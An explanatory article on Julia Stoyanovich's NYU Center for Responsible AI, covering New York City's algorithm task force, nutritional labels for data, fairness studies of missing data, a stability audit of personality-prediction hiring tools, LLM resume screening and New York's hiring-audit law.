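# The NYU Center for Responsible AI: Julia Stoyanovich's work on audits, hiring law and public education

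## The centre, its founding and its focus on data

The Center for Responsible AI is a research centre at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering in Brooklyn. The computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich founded it in 2020 with a colleague, Steven Kuyan, and directs it. Its staff research data engineering, fairness, transparency and privacy. They also advise governments and teach students, working professionals, government employees and the general public. Stoyanovich's research funders include the National Science Foundation, Pivotal Ventures, the Simons Foundation and Meta, a large developer of AI.

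NYU's *Center for Responsible AI Brochure* defines responsible AI as developing and using AI systems so that they benefit society, while weighing their ethical, legal and moral implications and keeping the risk of harm low. Few developers would disagree with that, and much of the centre's work is turning parts of the definition into something a person can test.

In *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich before New York City Council Committee on Technology*, Stoyanovich (2020) described an automated decision system by four features: it processes data about people, it helps make decisions that affect their lives and livelihoods, it combines human and automated judgement, and its stated goals are to improve efficiency and to promote, or at least not hinder, fair access to opportunity. Such a system need not involve AI, so a spreadsheet that scores loan applicants can qualify. An algorithm audit is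 a structured test of such a system against stated criteria, carried out by its maker, an invited party or an outsider. Many audits look for disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages a protected group at a higher rate than others, whether or not anyone intended it.

### The city task force

Stoyanovich's policy work began before the centre did. She had set up a research consortium, "Data, Responsibly", and in 2017 she became lead investigator on a National Science Foundation grant, shared with three other universities, for the foundations of responsible data management. In May 2018 Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed her to New York City's Automated Decision Systems Task Force, the first body of its kind in the United States.

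The City Council had ordered the task force in Local Law 49 of 2018, and its remit covered only software that city agencies use, such as the tools for assessing risks to children. The council wanted recommendations on six matters:

- which systems deserve scrutiny
- how a person affected by a decision could get an explanation
- how to find out whether a system falls harder on people of a particular race, age, gender or other protected group
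- what to do for those it harms
- what to publish about each system
- whether the city could archive systems and their data

Seventeen members and three chairs, all volunteers, had 18 months.

The task force's members spent much of that time asking to see a system. In April 2019, eleven months in, Stoyanovich and Barocas complained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* (2019) that the city had not identified "even a single system" to the members. Solon Barocas, of Microsoft Research and Cornell, also sat on the task force. City officials had cited privacy and security, but the two researchers answered that nobody could weigh those concerns without basic facts about real systems. They also described "ADS Cards", a form the members had developed to get specific details from a system's developers and operators. The city had made the task force abandon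 the cards at the start of the year, for reasons that remained unclear to the two researchers. They asked the council to press for examples, to give members a legal right to request them if that failed, to allow more time if necessary, and to supervise the effort more closely.

Members eventually reviewed four examples, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The final report of the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) names the departments but does not describe the systems or what the members learned from them. The main ones among its 27 recommendations are a central office to guide agencies, more public education, reporting by agencies on their highest-priority systems, and an internal process for checking those systems for disproportionate impact. Some members wanted the new office to have enforcement powers, but others disagreed, so the report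 does not recommend them.

The task force members also disagreed about what an automated decision system is. The law's definition covered any computerised algorithm that makes or assists decisions, which arguably includes a spreadsheet with a summation formula. Some members feared that such a broad definition would make the recommendations impossible to carry out. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* quotes a critique by Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, then also at NYU. Whittaker argued that the definition should stay broad and that a tool's context and purpose should decide whether it counts. Stoyanovich's four features, set out a year later, work in much the same way. They cover a spreadsheet that determines who gets benefits but not one used to order office supplies.

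In PoliticsNY's *Governing by Algorithms* (2019), Stoyanovich called the report "significant progress" but said the city could have done more from the beginning to give members access. Whittaker objected that it reflected the city's view and omitted much of the dissent. The mayor's office replied that 19 of the 20 participants had reached consensus. It also pointed to a new post, the Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, which de Blasio created by executive order that November. The title of AI Now's shadow report, *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), refers to the opacity of both the government process and the technology.

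Stoyanovich became more critical over time. In *Statement of Julia Stoyanovich*, Stoyanovich (2023) told US senators that the city's results had been "less than satisfactory so far" and that it had disclosed disappointingly few systems. She attributed this partly to the lack of an independent body overseeing the city's transparency efforts. The complaint of April 2019 holds up well. The task force itself acknowledged that consensus had sometimes meant choosing general recommendations over specific ones, and specific recommendations are hard to make when members have barely seen the systems.

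### Why start with the data

Stoyanovich's central research claim is that responsibility begins with the data, not the model. Before anyone trains a model, people have decided whom to count, what to ask them and how to handle missing answers. Testing the finished model may reveal an unfair result but not which of those decisions caused it. There is some evidence that missing answers are not evenly spread. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues, including Stoyanovich, examined five research datasets and found that certain data problems, including missing values, were more common among historically disadvantaged groups.

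*Still More Shades of Null*, by Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2025), is the centre's most extensive experiment on how to handle missing values. It came out of RAI for Ukraine, a programme that the centre runs with the Ukrainian Catholic University in Lviv to involve Ukrainian students in research. Machine-learning models generally cannot handle an empty cell, so an analyst must either delete the row or fill in a guess. Statisticians call filling in a guess imputation, and the right guess depends on why the cell is empty.

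Take a table of job applicants, with columns for salary and years of experience. Let X stand for the data and R for the record of which cells are empty. The statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three cases in 1976:

- **Missing completely at random.** A clerical error wiped out some salaries. The gaps have nothing to do with the applicants, so P(R | X) = P(R).
- **Missing at random.** Applicants with less experience withhold their salaries more often. The table records experience, so the observed columns explain the gaps: P(R | X) = P(R | X observed).
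- **Missing not at random.** Applicants with low salaries withhold them because they are low, and nothing else in the table gives this away. Here P(R | X) ≠ P(R | X observed).

Confusing the cases can do harm. Suppose older women withhold their salaries because they expect discrimination, and an analyst fills the gaps as if a clerk had lost the numbers at random. The analyst may then underestimate those women's salaries, and a model trained on these low estimates will reinforce the pay gap.

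The researchers deliberately removed values from seven complete datasets in fields such as hiring, lending and healthcare, ranging from 952 to 302,640 rows. In the basic experiments, 30% of the rows had gaps. The researchers tried to make the gaps socially realistic. In one scenario for a diabetes dataset, for example, they removed family history with probability 0.2 for women and 0.1 for men. They also mixed the three mechanisms, and changed the mechanism or the rate between training and testing, as may happen once a system is in use. They tested 15 ways of handling the gaps and six types of model, for a total of 29,736 runs.

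They scored each model on accuracy, fairness and stability. For accuracy they used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses. For fairness they compared true positive rates, meaning the share of people who merit a positive decision and get one, between disadvantaged and privileged groups. For stability they trained 50 versions of each model, each on a random 80% of the training data, and counted how often the versions agreed about a person:

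label stability = |votes for − votes against| / 50

If 45 versions accept an applicant and 5 reject her, the score is 0.8. If they split evenly, the score is 0 and her result depends on which version the employer runs. A model can be accurate on average and still give unstable results for individuals, which is why the centre also tested two commercial hiring tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, for stability.

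No method of filling in missing values was best in every case. Deleting incomplete rows was generally the worst choice and lowered F1 by up to 0.1 on the diabetes data, but it improved fairness on a bank-marketing dataset. Methods that needed more computation were not always worth using. Filling in the median or the most common value took under a second on the largest dataset and was often competitive, while the slowest method needed about 29 hours.

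BoostClean, which cleans the data and trains the model in a single process, showed the clearest trade-off. On a dataset about income, it scored 0.08 lower on F1 than the other methods but cut the gap in true positive rates from about 0.1 to nearly zero. On law-school data it widened the gap slightly, from 0.08 to 0.1, so an analyst who had seen only one of these datasets would have misjudged its effect on the gap in the other.

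Picking a method by how well it guesses missing values does not ensure a fair model. On the diabetes data, four methods guessed almost equally well for both groups, yet the resulting models had fairness gaps ranging from 0.04 to 0.12. When the pattern of missing values changed between training and testing, fairness moved in no consistent direction, even for a method whose accuracy held steady. A team could therefore choose the method that performed best in development and still deploy a model that is less fair than the team had measured.

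All of these gaps were artificial, because almost no datasets have well-documented natural ones. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that the real damage is probably larger than they measured, but that is an assumption. The detailed results on changing patterns also come from the diabetes dataset, the smallest of the seven.

The study gives mixed support to the claim that data comes first. Most filling methods preserved the model's fairness on complete data, whether good or bad. When the three mechanisms were present together, no single filling method had a correlation with fairness above 0.1 in either direction, while one type of deep-learning model reached 0.55. The results are good evidence for checking the data and the model together, but weaker evidence for ranking the data above the model.

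### Labels for rankings, searches and statistics

People who rely on a system need some way to see the choices made about its data. Stoyanovich proposes a nutritional label, a short standard disclosure modelled on the ones on food packaging. The idea began with rankings. In *Refining the Concept of a Nutritional Label for Data and Models*, Stoyanovich and Howe built on an earlier argument that whoever produces a ranking should be responsible for making it transparent. Their tool, Ranking Facts, summarises how a ranking was produced and gives information on its fairness and stability. Ideally, software generates the label while producing the ranking or dataset, so nobody has to write it afterwards.

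In her 2020 testimony, Stoyanovich set three requirements for a label, with job applicants in mind. It should be short and clear enough to understand, give the reader something to act on, and allow comparison across vendors and positions. Comparison implies a common standard, since readers cannot compare labels from companies that each choose their own measures. A shorter label also describes its subject less exactly.

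Stoyanovich's best example of a bad disclosure comes from her own family. New York City assigns middle-school places by lottery, and under public pressure the education department began giving parents their child's lottery number, a long hexadecimal string that few of them could use. She told the senators that only the first two characters matter, and that her son's "a5" meant roughly the 65th percentile.

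A 2023 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* examined how professional recruiters use LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool that takes queries with AND, OR and NOT and returns a ranked list of candidates. Mona Sloane, then a senior research scientist at the centre, led the study, and Stoyanovich was a co-author. NYU Tandon's *Julia Stoyanovich* profile page has a summary. The recruiters double-checked the results and often went back to adjust their keywords. They told the researchers that not knowing how the tool worked made it harder to recruit for diversity.

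The team's proposal, "contextual transparency", is a procedure for designing a label for one profession and one tool. Designers first interview users about what they need to know, then work out what data goes into the system and how it returns results. Finally, they tie the label to an outcome the users want, such as a more diverse pool of candidates. The label for LinkedIn Recruiter would have a fixed part explaining how the tool works and a part that changes with each search. The researchers suggested using interviews, diaries and A/B tests to find out whether the label helps. Until someone runs those studies, the case for it rests on what recruiters say they lack. Tailoring labels to each profession is also in tension with the comparability that Stoyanovich asked for in 2020.

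In February 2026 she presented the label at the United Nations to senior officials from national statistical agencies. NYU Tandon's *From Brooklyn to the United Nations* recounts her example of someone asking an AI system about a country's GDP. The answer may sound confident but mix outdated releases, ignore revisions, and leave out the uncertainty and the institution that produced the figure. She proposed attaching machine-readable labels to official statistics, giving their provenance, vintage (which release a figure belongs to), uncertainty and conditions of use. Software reads these labels first, so they need not be short. But they help the public only if AI companies choose to have their systems include the labels' contents in answers, and statistical agencies cannot make them do so.

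### Testimony in Washington

In her statement to the Senate's AI Insight Forum in November 2023, Stoyanovich argued mainly for legal requirements. She asked Congress to mandate public disclosure of AI use, starting with the federal government, and to have an independent body enforce it. She also asked for an inquiry into AI's environmental harm and for much more federal money for responsible AI research and education, partly from a "high-impact AI tax" modelled on a carbon tax. She argued that for-profit companies could no more lead this research than oil companies could lead research on climate change. Her own funding from Meta is slightly at odds with that position, although she did allow for industry participation where appropriate.

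On 8 April 2025 Stoyanovich appeared before a House subcommittee at a hearing on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models had alarmed lawmakers. Her recommendations concerned DeepSeek's implications for American national security and competitive advantage, according to the ADM+S Centre's *DeepSeek and the Future of AI* (2025). TechTarget reported that suggestions from the experts at the hearing included more federal research funding, continued export controls and a federal framework for AI.

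## Testing whether a hiring tool gives consistent results

Humantic AI and Crystal sell software that predicts a job applicant's personality from a resume or a LinkedIn profile. Employers can rank applicants by how closely they match an ideal candidate. Between November 2020 and September 2021, a team from the centre gave both tools different versions of the same people's information to see whether the scores stayed consistent. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) concluded that neither tool was consistent enough to count as a valid test.

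### Consistency and validity

A test is valid if it measures what its maker says it measures. It is stable if small or irrelevant changes in the input produce only small changes in the result. A bathroom scale that shows 60 kilos one minute and 75 the next cannot be right both times, so a test has to be stable to be valid. But a stable test can still be invalid. An employer who ranked applicants by shoe size would get the same ranking every time and learn nothing about who would do the job well. An audit of stability can therefore show that a hiring tool is invalid, but not that it is valid.

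Psychologists have long argued about whether personality tests belong in hiring. A 1965 review found little evidence that the tests predict performance at work. The tests became more accepted in the 1990s with the "Big Five" model, which scores openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Humantic AI reports Big Five scores, and both tools use DiSC, a less studied model with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. The DiSC website advises against using the model to screen applicants.

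The researchers took no side in that argument. They tested the assumptions vendors had built into their products, an approach they took from *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022). Mona Sloane worked on both papers. She and her co-authors argued that checking a hiring tool for demographic balance is not enough, because the tool may rest on a false idea about people. They proposed that auditors record a tool's name, stage in the hiring process, goal, data and function, as well as the assumption behind it and the origin of that assumption. One of their examples is Humantic AI, which rests on the assumption that personality predicts fit for a job. They trace this assumption to the idea that personality is stable over time.

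The audit followed only part of this plan. Sloane and colleagues want auditors to ask whether a tool's premises are sound, but Rhea and colleagues accepted the premises and tested whether the products satisfied them. An outsider can answer that narrower question by buying a subscription (the team spent about $3,000 on both tools), and a vendor cannot dismiss the answer as hostility to personality testing.

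### How the audit worked

The method has eight steps:

1. Describe how employers use the tool, what goes into it and what comes out.
2. Identify what the vendor assumes about stability. Both vendors let employers compare applicants scored from different file types, from different sources and at different times, which assumes that none of these affects the score.
3. List the features to vary, such as the file format.
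4. Collect realistic data. The team recruited 94 NYU graduate students in computing, data science and engineering, of whom 89 supplied resumes and 92 supplied LinkedIn addresses.
5. Make pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and as little else as possible.
6. Choose the measures and the pass marks.
7. Run the inputs through the tool.
8. Calculate how much the scores changed.

The main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two rankings of the same people. It is 1 if the rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For n people without ties, where d is the number of places a person moves:

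ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a tool ranks five candidates 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 when it reads their resumes as PDFs and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 when it reads them as plain text. Four candidates move by one place, so the squared rank differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The team took its pass marks from a textbook on psychological testing: at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for tests used to make decisions about individuals. This tool fails, even though nobody moved more than one place. The candidate in first place also changes, which matters a great deal if the employer has only one job to fill.

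A correlation cannot detect a general shift in scores. If every candidate scored ten points higher on LinkedIn than on a resume, the ranking would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. But an employer who scored some people from LinkedIn and others from resumes would favour the first group. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether the changes in each person's score lean in one direction more than chance would explain. The team ran 20 of these tests on Crystal and 99 on Humantic AI, and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of tests.

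The third measure, L1 distance, is the total change in a person's scores, ignoring plus and minus signs. Crystal's four scores always add up to 100. If they go from 5, 10, 25 and 60 to 5, 10, 55 and 30, the L1 distance is 30 + 30 = 60. The team divided each distance by the largest possible change, which is 200 for Crystal, so the result in this example is 0.3.

### Results for Crystal and Humantic AI

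The table gives the lowest and highest correlations that Rhea and colleagues found among the traits each tool scores. Anything below 0.90 fails.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the resume | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn link added to the resume | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| LinkedIn profile instead of a resume | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.090 to 0.394 |
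| Same resume a month later | 1.000 | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |

Crystal's scores changed with the file format. When a PDF replaced plain text, two students' steadiness scores rose from about 30 to about 60, and two others' roughly halved. The team had scored the PDFs about four months before the text files, so an update to Crystal's software could explain some of the change. The researchers thought this unlikely, because Crystal gave identical scores to the same text files a month apart.

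The comparison between resumes and LinkedIn profiles is cleaner because the team ran both through Crystal on the same day. The correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.233 to 0.526. Some difference is natural because a resume and a LinkedIn profile contain different text, but Crystal let employers rank a person scored from one against a person scored from the other. With correlations this low, an applicant's rank depended heavily on which one the employer used. Rhea and colleagues report no significant general shift in Crystal's scores, although their appendix lists a p-value of 0.0012 for influence in this comparison, which is below their significance threshold of 0.0025.

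Humantic AI's scores were consistent across file formats but changed substantially when a resume included a LinkedIn link. Scores for resumes with the link had correlations of only 0.077 to 0.688 with scores for the same resumes without it, and median extraversion rose from 4.14 to 6.38 on a ten-point scale. The time between the two runs cannot explain much of this, because scores for unchanged resumes barely moved in a month and the paper's table of dates shows the runs about two weeks apart, although its main text gives the gap as four months.

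The researchers found the likely cause early in the audit. When a document contained both a LinkedIn address and an email address, Humantic AI took information from LinkedIn and stored a link between the two. It then returned the same personality for that email address every time, even when the researchers submitted a page that was blank apart from the email. The resulting profile showed a name, photo and job history that appeared only on LinkedIn. The researchers used their own accounts for these experiments. They also found that a resume containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" could change the score of the linked LinkedIn profile, so a stranger could in principle tamper with someone's result. In one case, the software linked a student's LinkedIn profile to the email address of a person the student had listed as a reference.

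Humantic AI's website had an opt-out form that did not work. After the researchers entered participants' details, the old scores stayed on the dashboard and a new account still produced new scores. The researchers thought this might violate the right to deletion in California's privacy law.

A week into the audit, Humantic AI's representatives realized what the team was doing and offered to collaborate. To avoid a conflict of interest, the researchers declined and gave up a chance to examine the company's data and models, which might have explained the changes in scores. They also could not rule out that Humantic AI had altered its software after discovering the audit, though they had no reason to think so.

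The sample was small and narrow. Similar people tend to get similar scores, so a small change in scores can reorder them, and a more varied group might have produced higher correlations. The researchers replied that employers do compare applicants with similar backgrounds. The results over 7 to 10 months are weaker evidence than the same-day ones, because students may have rewritten their profiles and the vendors may have updated their software. The team also left out the "job fit" and "match" scores that employers use to rank people, since it did not know how an employer would define an ideal candidate. The audit therefore does not show that anyone was denied a job because of a file format, or that either tool discriminates.

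Even allowing for this, Crystal's same-day result is far below any accepted standard. Stoyanovich (2023) used the findings in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich* to argue that audits under New York City's hiring law should test both whether a tool works and whether it is biased.

### Screening with language models

Those results describe two products as they were more than five years ago. Employers have since begun to screen resumes with large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Recent studies suggest that these models give fairly consistent results when they process the same information again, but that the results can still change with how an employer or applicant presents it.

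In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) applied similar stability tests to 13 versions of free chatbots from mid-2025. Each scored the same fictional resumes three times. Ten of the 13 had good or excellent agreement between runs by the usual benchmarks, but only two reached a rank correlation of 0.90, the minimum in the centre's audit.

A hiring tool can give stable scores and still fail to distinguish suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. The fast version of xAI's Grok gave nearly the same score each time it read the same anonymous resume, but it also scored different candidates nearly the same. For a job as a human resources manager, it gave 92 to someone with that background, 92 to a call-centre team manager and 89 to a finance manager. On two of the three resumes, its average score was the same for every racial and gender group of names, so a test for bias alone could have made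 it look fair. Webster calls this an "illusion of neutrality". ChatGPT's fast version distinguished the candidates much better, scoring them 83, 61 and 24.

Giving a tool the same resume twice is an easy test of its consistency. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) changed the wording, structure and polish of resumes while keeping the evidence of competence the same. Of the models they tested, Llama-3.1-8B was the best at picking the stronger candidate, yet it reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates when the presentation changed. Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small, older models, so the figures may overstate the problem for the best current ones.

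Larger models have a similar weakness. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four open-weight models on 210 resumes for 14 jobs. All four picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. Two of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, picked it less than half the time when it came first. Scoring each resume separately avoids this problem, and scores out of 100 also reflected missing qualifications better than a pass or fail did. But the cut-off score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer who changes models would have to reset it.

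The same study found no significant difference on average between surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and other Indian surnames, but individual scores could still diverge sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the same technology resume. After the researchers removed two qualifications from both copies, it gave them 55 and 78. An average across many names can hide such differences, just as it can hide the effect of a file format that doubles one person's score and halves another's.

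These three studies tested general-purpose models in simulated hiring, so they do not show how Humantic AI or Crystal performs today. Commercial products may add safeguards or problems of their own.

### Whether explanations hold steady

The centre has also asked whether explanations of a model's decisions are consistent. A person rejected by a model may want to know which facts counted against them. SHAP, a widely used method, explains a prediction by dividing the credit for it among the model's inputs. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together.

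Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 50% chance of repaying a loan. Given only one applicant's age, it estimates 40%. Given only her savings, it estimates 60%, and given both, 45%. Age lowers the estimate by 10 points if it is added first and by 15 if it is added after savings, so its Shapley value is the average, −12.5. Savings raise the estimate by 10 points if added first and by 5 if added after age, so their Shapley value is +7.5. The two values add up to the 5-point drop from 50% to 45%.

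The ranking of what mattered for a person's result depends on how an analyst represents the data. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) grouped ages into ranges, a routine step in preparing data, and found that age could move by as many as 20 places in that ranking. They retrained the model for that experiment, so some of the movement may reflect a real change in how it used age. In another example, though, the model stayed the same and age still fell from first place to fifth. A company could use this to hide from an auditor how much its model relies on age.

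Twenty places is probably an extreme case. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a later comparison of SHAP with another method, grouping values materially changed the SHAP explanation in a large majority of cases but barely changed the feature rankings.

Explanations can also change when the data and the model stay the same. With 16 inputs, an exact calculation needs 32,768 combinations for each input, so the software usually takes a sample. It also fills in the inputs it leaves out with values from a sample of other people, and a different sample can give a different explanation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the method five times for each person, with 100 other people in each sample. For one type of neural network on a large credit dataset, the most important input differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs.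 On two much smaller datasets, by contrast, a person's usual top input ranked first in 96 to 97% of runs.

Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. One run on 9,000 people from the large credit dataset took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so five runs would be slow for a whole customer base. At that rate, five runs for one rejected applicant would take less than a minute.

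## New York City's hiring law: the bias audit and the notice to applicants

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from screening applicants with certain software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software in advance. The law does not require the kind of stability test the centre ran on Humantic AI and Crystal. Stoyanovich supported the bill from the start and spent more than two years asking the city to make its audits and notices more useful.

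### From bill to enforcement

As Stoyanovich's consortium Data, Responsibly described it, the original bill, Int 1894-2020, would have prohibited vendors from selling tools that failed to meet its conditions. By the time the City Council passed the bill in November 2021, the duty to comply had moved from vendors to employers. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) records that the mayor had sent a message of necessity, which allows a vote without the usual waiting period. The bill became law that December.

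The law applies to automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, the version that passed, an employer using such a tool must:

- have an independent auditor test it no more than a year before use
- publish a summary of the latest audit and the date on which it began using the tool
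- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess
- disclose the type and source of the data and how long it keeps them, either on its website or within 30 days of a written request

The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000, plus penalties for each applicant it failed to notify.

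The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had to turn the law into detailed rules. It published two drafts, held a hearing on each and adopted the final version in April 2023. The law had taken effect that January, but the department didn't begin enforcing it until 5 July 2023.

The final rule narrowed the law considerably. Under the DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover an employer that gives a tool's score and an interview equal weight.

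The law also does not cover the search for candidates. According to the DCWP's answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), software that scans a resume bank or invites people to apply is excluded because those people have not yet applied for a specific job. But bias can begin during this search, and a bias audit does not include people who never hear of a job. In her testimony, Stoyanovich described an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University with simulated web users who differed only in their stated gender. Google showed an advertisement for coaching towards highly paid executive jobs 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group.

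### How to calculate an impact ratio

The bias audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance to an interview. The men's rate is 50% and the women's is 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

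Another 20 rejected applicants might not have stated their sex. If all of them were women, the women's rate would be 40 out of 120, or 33.3%, and their ratio about 0.67. If all 20 were men, the men's rate would fall to 41.7% and the women's ratio would rise to 0.96. The DCWP's rule excludes them from the calculation, so the published ratio stays at 0.8. The summary must give their number, so a reader can at least see that the true ratio could be different. The department does not let employers guess an applicant's sex or race from other information.

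For a tool that gives scores, the auditor first finds the median score of all applicants. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. This method can miss a large difference between groups. Suppose a tool scores equal numbers of men and women. Half the men get 95 and half get 45, while half the women get 55 and half get 10. The median is 50, half of each group scores above it, and the impact ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews only people with scores over 90 will see no women. Holistic AI, an auditing company, raised this problem of clustered scores in a comment that appears in the DCWP's consultation record, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

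Small groups also cause a problem, because one more selection can change the impact ratio substantially. In the DCWP's own example of an audit, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must explain why and still publish the group's numbers.

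The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. The DCWP says the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish the result and keep using the tool, although the employer may be violating federal, state or city anti-discrimination laws.

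### Stoyanovich's requests

Stoyanovich told the City Council in November 2020 that she was in "strong support" of the bill, but warned that much more work was needed to make the audits and disclosures "more than a rubber stamp". Some people argued that the pandemic had left the city too short of money to oversee hiring software. She replied that nobody would be comfortable selling food or medicine without knowing whether it was safe and did any good. She also offered the help of the centre and other academics.

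Her main request was that audits test whether a tool works, including whether it can identify promising candidates better than a coin flip. A coin flip would advance about half of the men, half of the women and half of every racial group, so with enough applicants every impact ratio would be close to 1. A tool that chose candidates at random would therefore do very well in a bias audit, even though its choices would be unrelated to who can do the job.

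Federal guidelines do not fill this gap. They generally expect an employer to show that a test is related to the job only when the test has a disparate impact, and a coin flip has none. The city could have required more, because the law says that a bias audit shall "include but not be limited to" a test of disparate impact. But checking whether a tool predicts job performance is harder than counting who advanced, which an employer can do as soon as the tool has run. The employer learns how well people perform only after hiring them, and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. A stability test like the centre's does not need that information, and would at least catch a tool that scores applicants at random.

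Stoyanovich also wanted auditors to explain why each feature a tool uses is relevant to the job. Even a legitimate measure can reflect unequal opportunities. For example, average scores on the mathematics section of the SAT, a college admissions test, differ across racial groups. She was harsher about software that predicts performance from body language in a video interview, calling it "an elaborate random number generator" at best.

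In March 2021 Stoyanovich also wrote an opinion article for *The New York Times* with Alexandra Reeve Givens and Hilke Schellmann, calling for laws against racism and sexism in hiring technology. The most prominent thread in the readers' comments was about age, which the bill did not cover. She cited those comments when she asked the DCWP to extend the audits.

That September, she argued in *The Wall Street Journal* that employers should tell candidates why they were rejected. She proposed two versions of the nutritional label. A "posting label" would summarise the screening process before people apply, so that they could opt out of part of it or ask for an accommodation. A "decision label" would show rejected applicants how well they met the requirements, how they compared with other applicants, and how the employer obtained the information.

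By January 2023 her emphasis had moved to the notice to applicants. She told the DCWP that its rule-making had dealt almost entirely with the bias audit, which she did not consider the most important part of the law. She thought the notice could do more for applicants, because a person who knows what a tool looks for can challenge a requirement that makes no sense. The table compares her requests with the final rule.

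| Request | Final rule |
|---|---|
| Test whether the tool works | Not required |
| Test for bias by age and disability | Not required |
| Test combinations of sex and race | Required |
| Use uniform, public criteria | A common formula, but no standard for test data or statistical significance |
| Involve job seekers in setting standards | No formal role |
| Give applicants a standard posting label | A notice with no standard format, which need not be specific to the job |

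In her January 2023 testimony, she wrongly complained that the rules left out combined groups. The DCWP had already added them to its December 2022 draft.

The law lets applicants request an alternative selection process, but under the rule, employers do not have to provide one. Employers must explain in the notice how to request an alternative if one is available.

### Too weak or too burdensome

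Civil-liberties and labour groups thought the bill could do harm. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020) opposed the November 2020 version, testifying that it would "give cover to vendors" selling discriminatory systems and offer applicants negligible protection. In a letter to the bill's sponsor, *Intro 1894-2020* (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, 2021), other groups went further and asked the council to drop the audit and impose a complete moratorium on the tools. They shared much of Stoyanovich's criticism of the audit, but she thought the bill was worth passing and improving later.

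NYU Langone Health, the hospital system of Stoyanovich's own university, objected to the ten-day wait. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, and said that delays would prolong staff shortages. The DCWP's guidance largely removes the problem by letting an employer post one general notice on its website, wait ten business days and then use the tool for any later job. But nurses and accountants are unlikely to learn much about how the employer will judge them from a notice that covers both, so it is less like the label Stoyanovich wanted.

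Mike Fetzer, another commenter, asked the DCWP to drop "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the definition, so that the law would cover only AI and machine learning. In written comments to the DCWP (2023), the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, asked for clearer audit requirements. A commenter who gave only the name Tim defended the software more broadly. He argued that a recruiter who scans a resume for ten seconds may be biased and leaves no record of why an applicant was rejected, whereas a low score on a programming test is at least a reason that someone can examine. This is a fair objection to judging tools against an ideal recruiter, but it also supports validity testing, because it assumes that the programming test measures programming.

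Stoyanovich complained that vendors, employers and would-be auditors had dominated the discussion, while the job seekers the law was meant to protect were hardly heard. The record of the second consultation partly supports her. Of its 19 online comments, several came from auditing and software companies and one from the NYCLU, but none came from a named union or job seekers' group. The first witness at the hearing was from ADP, a large payroll and human resources company, according to the DCWP's transcript (2023).

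### What employers have published

Employers have published few bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

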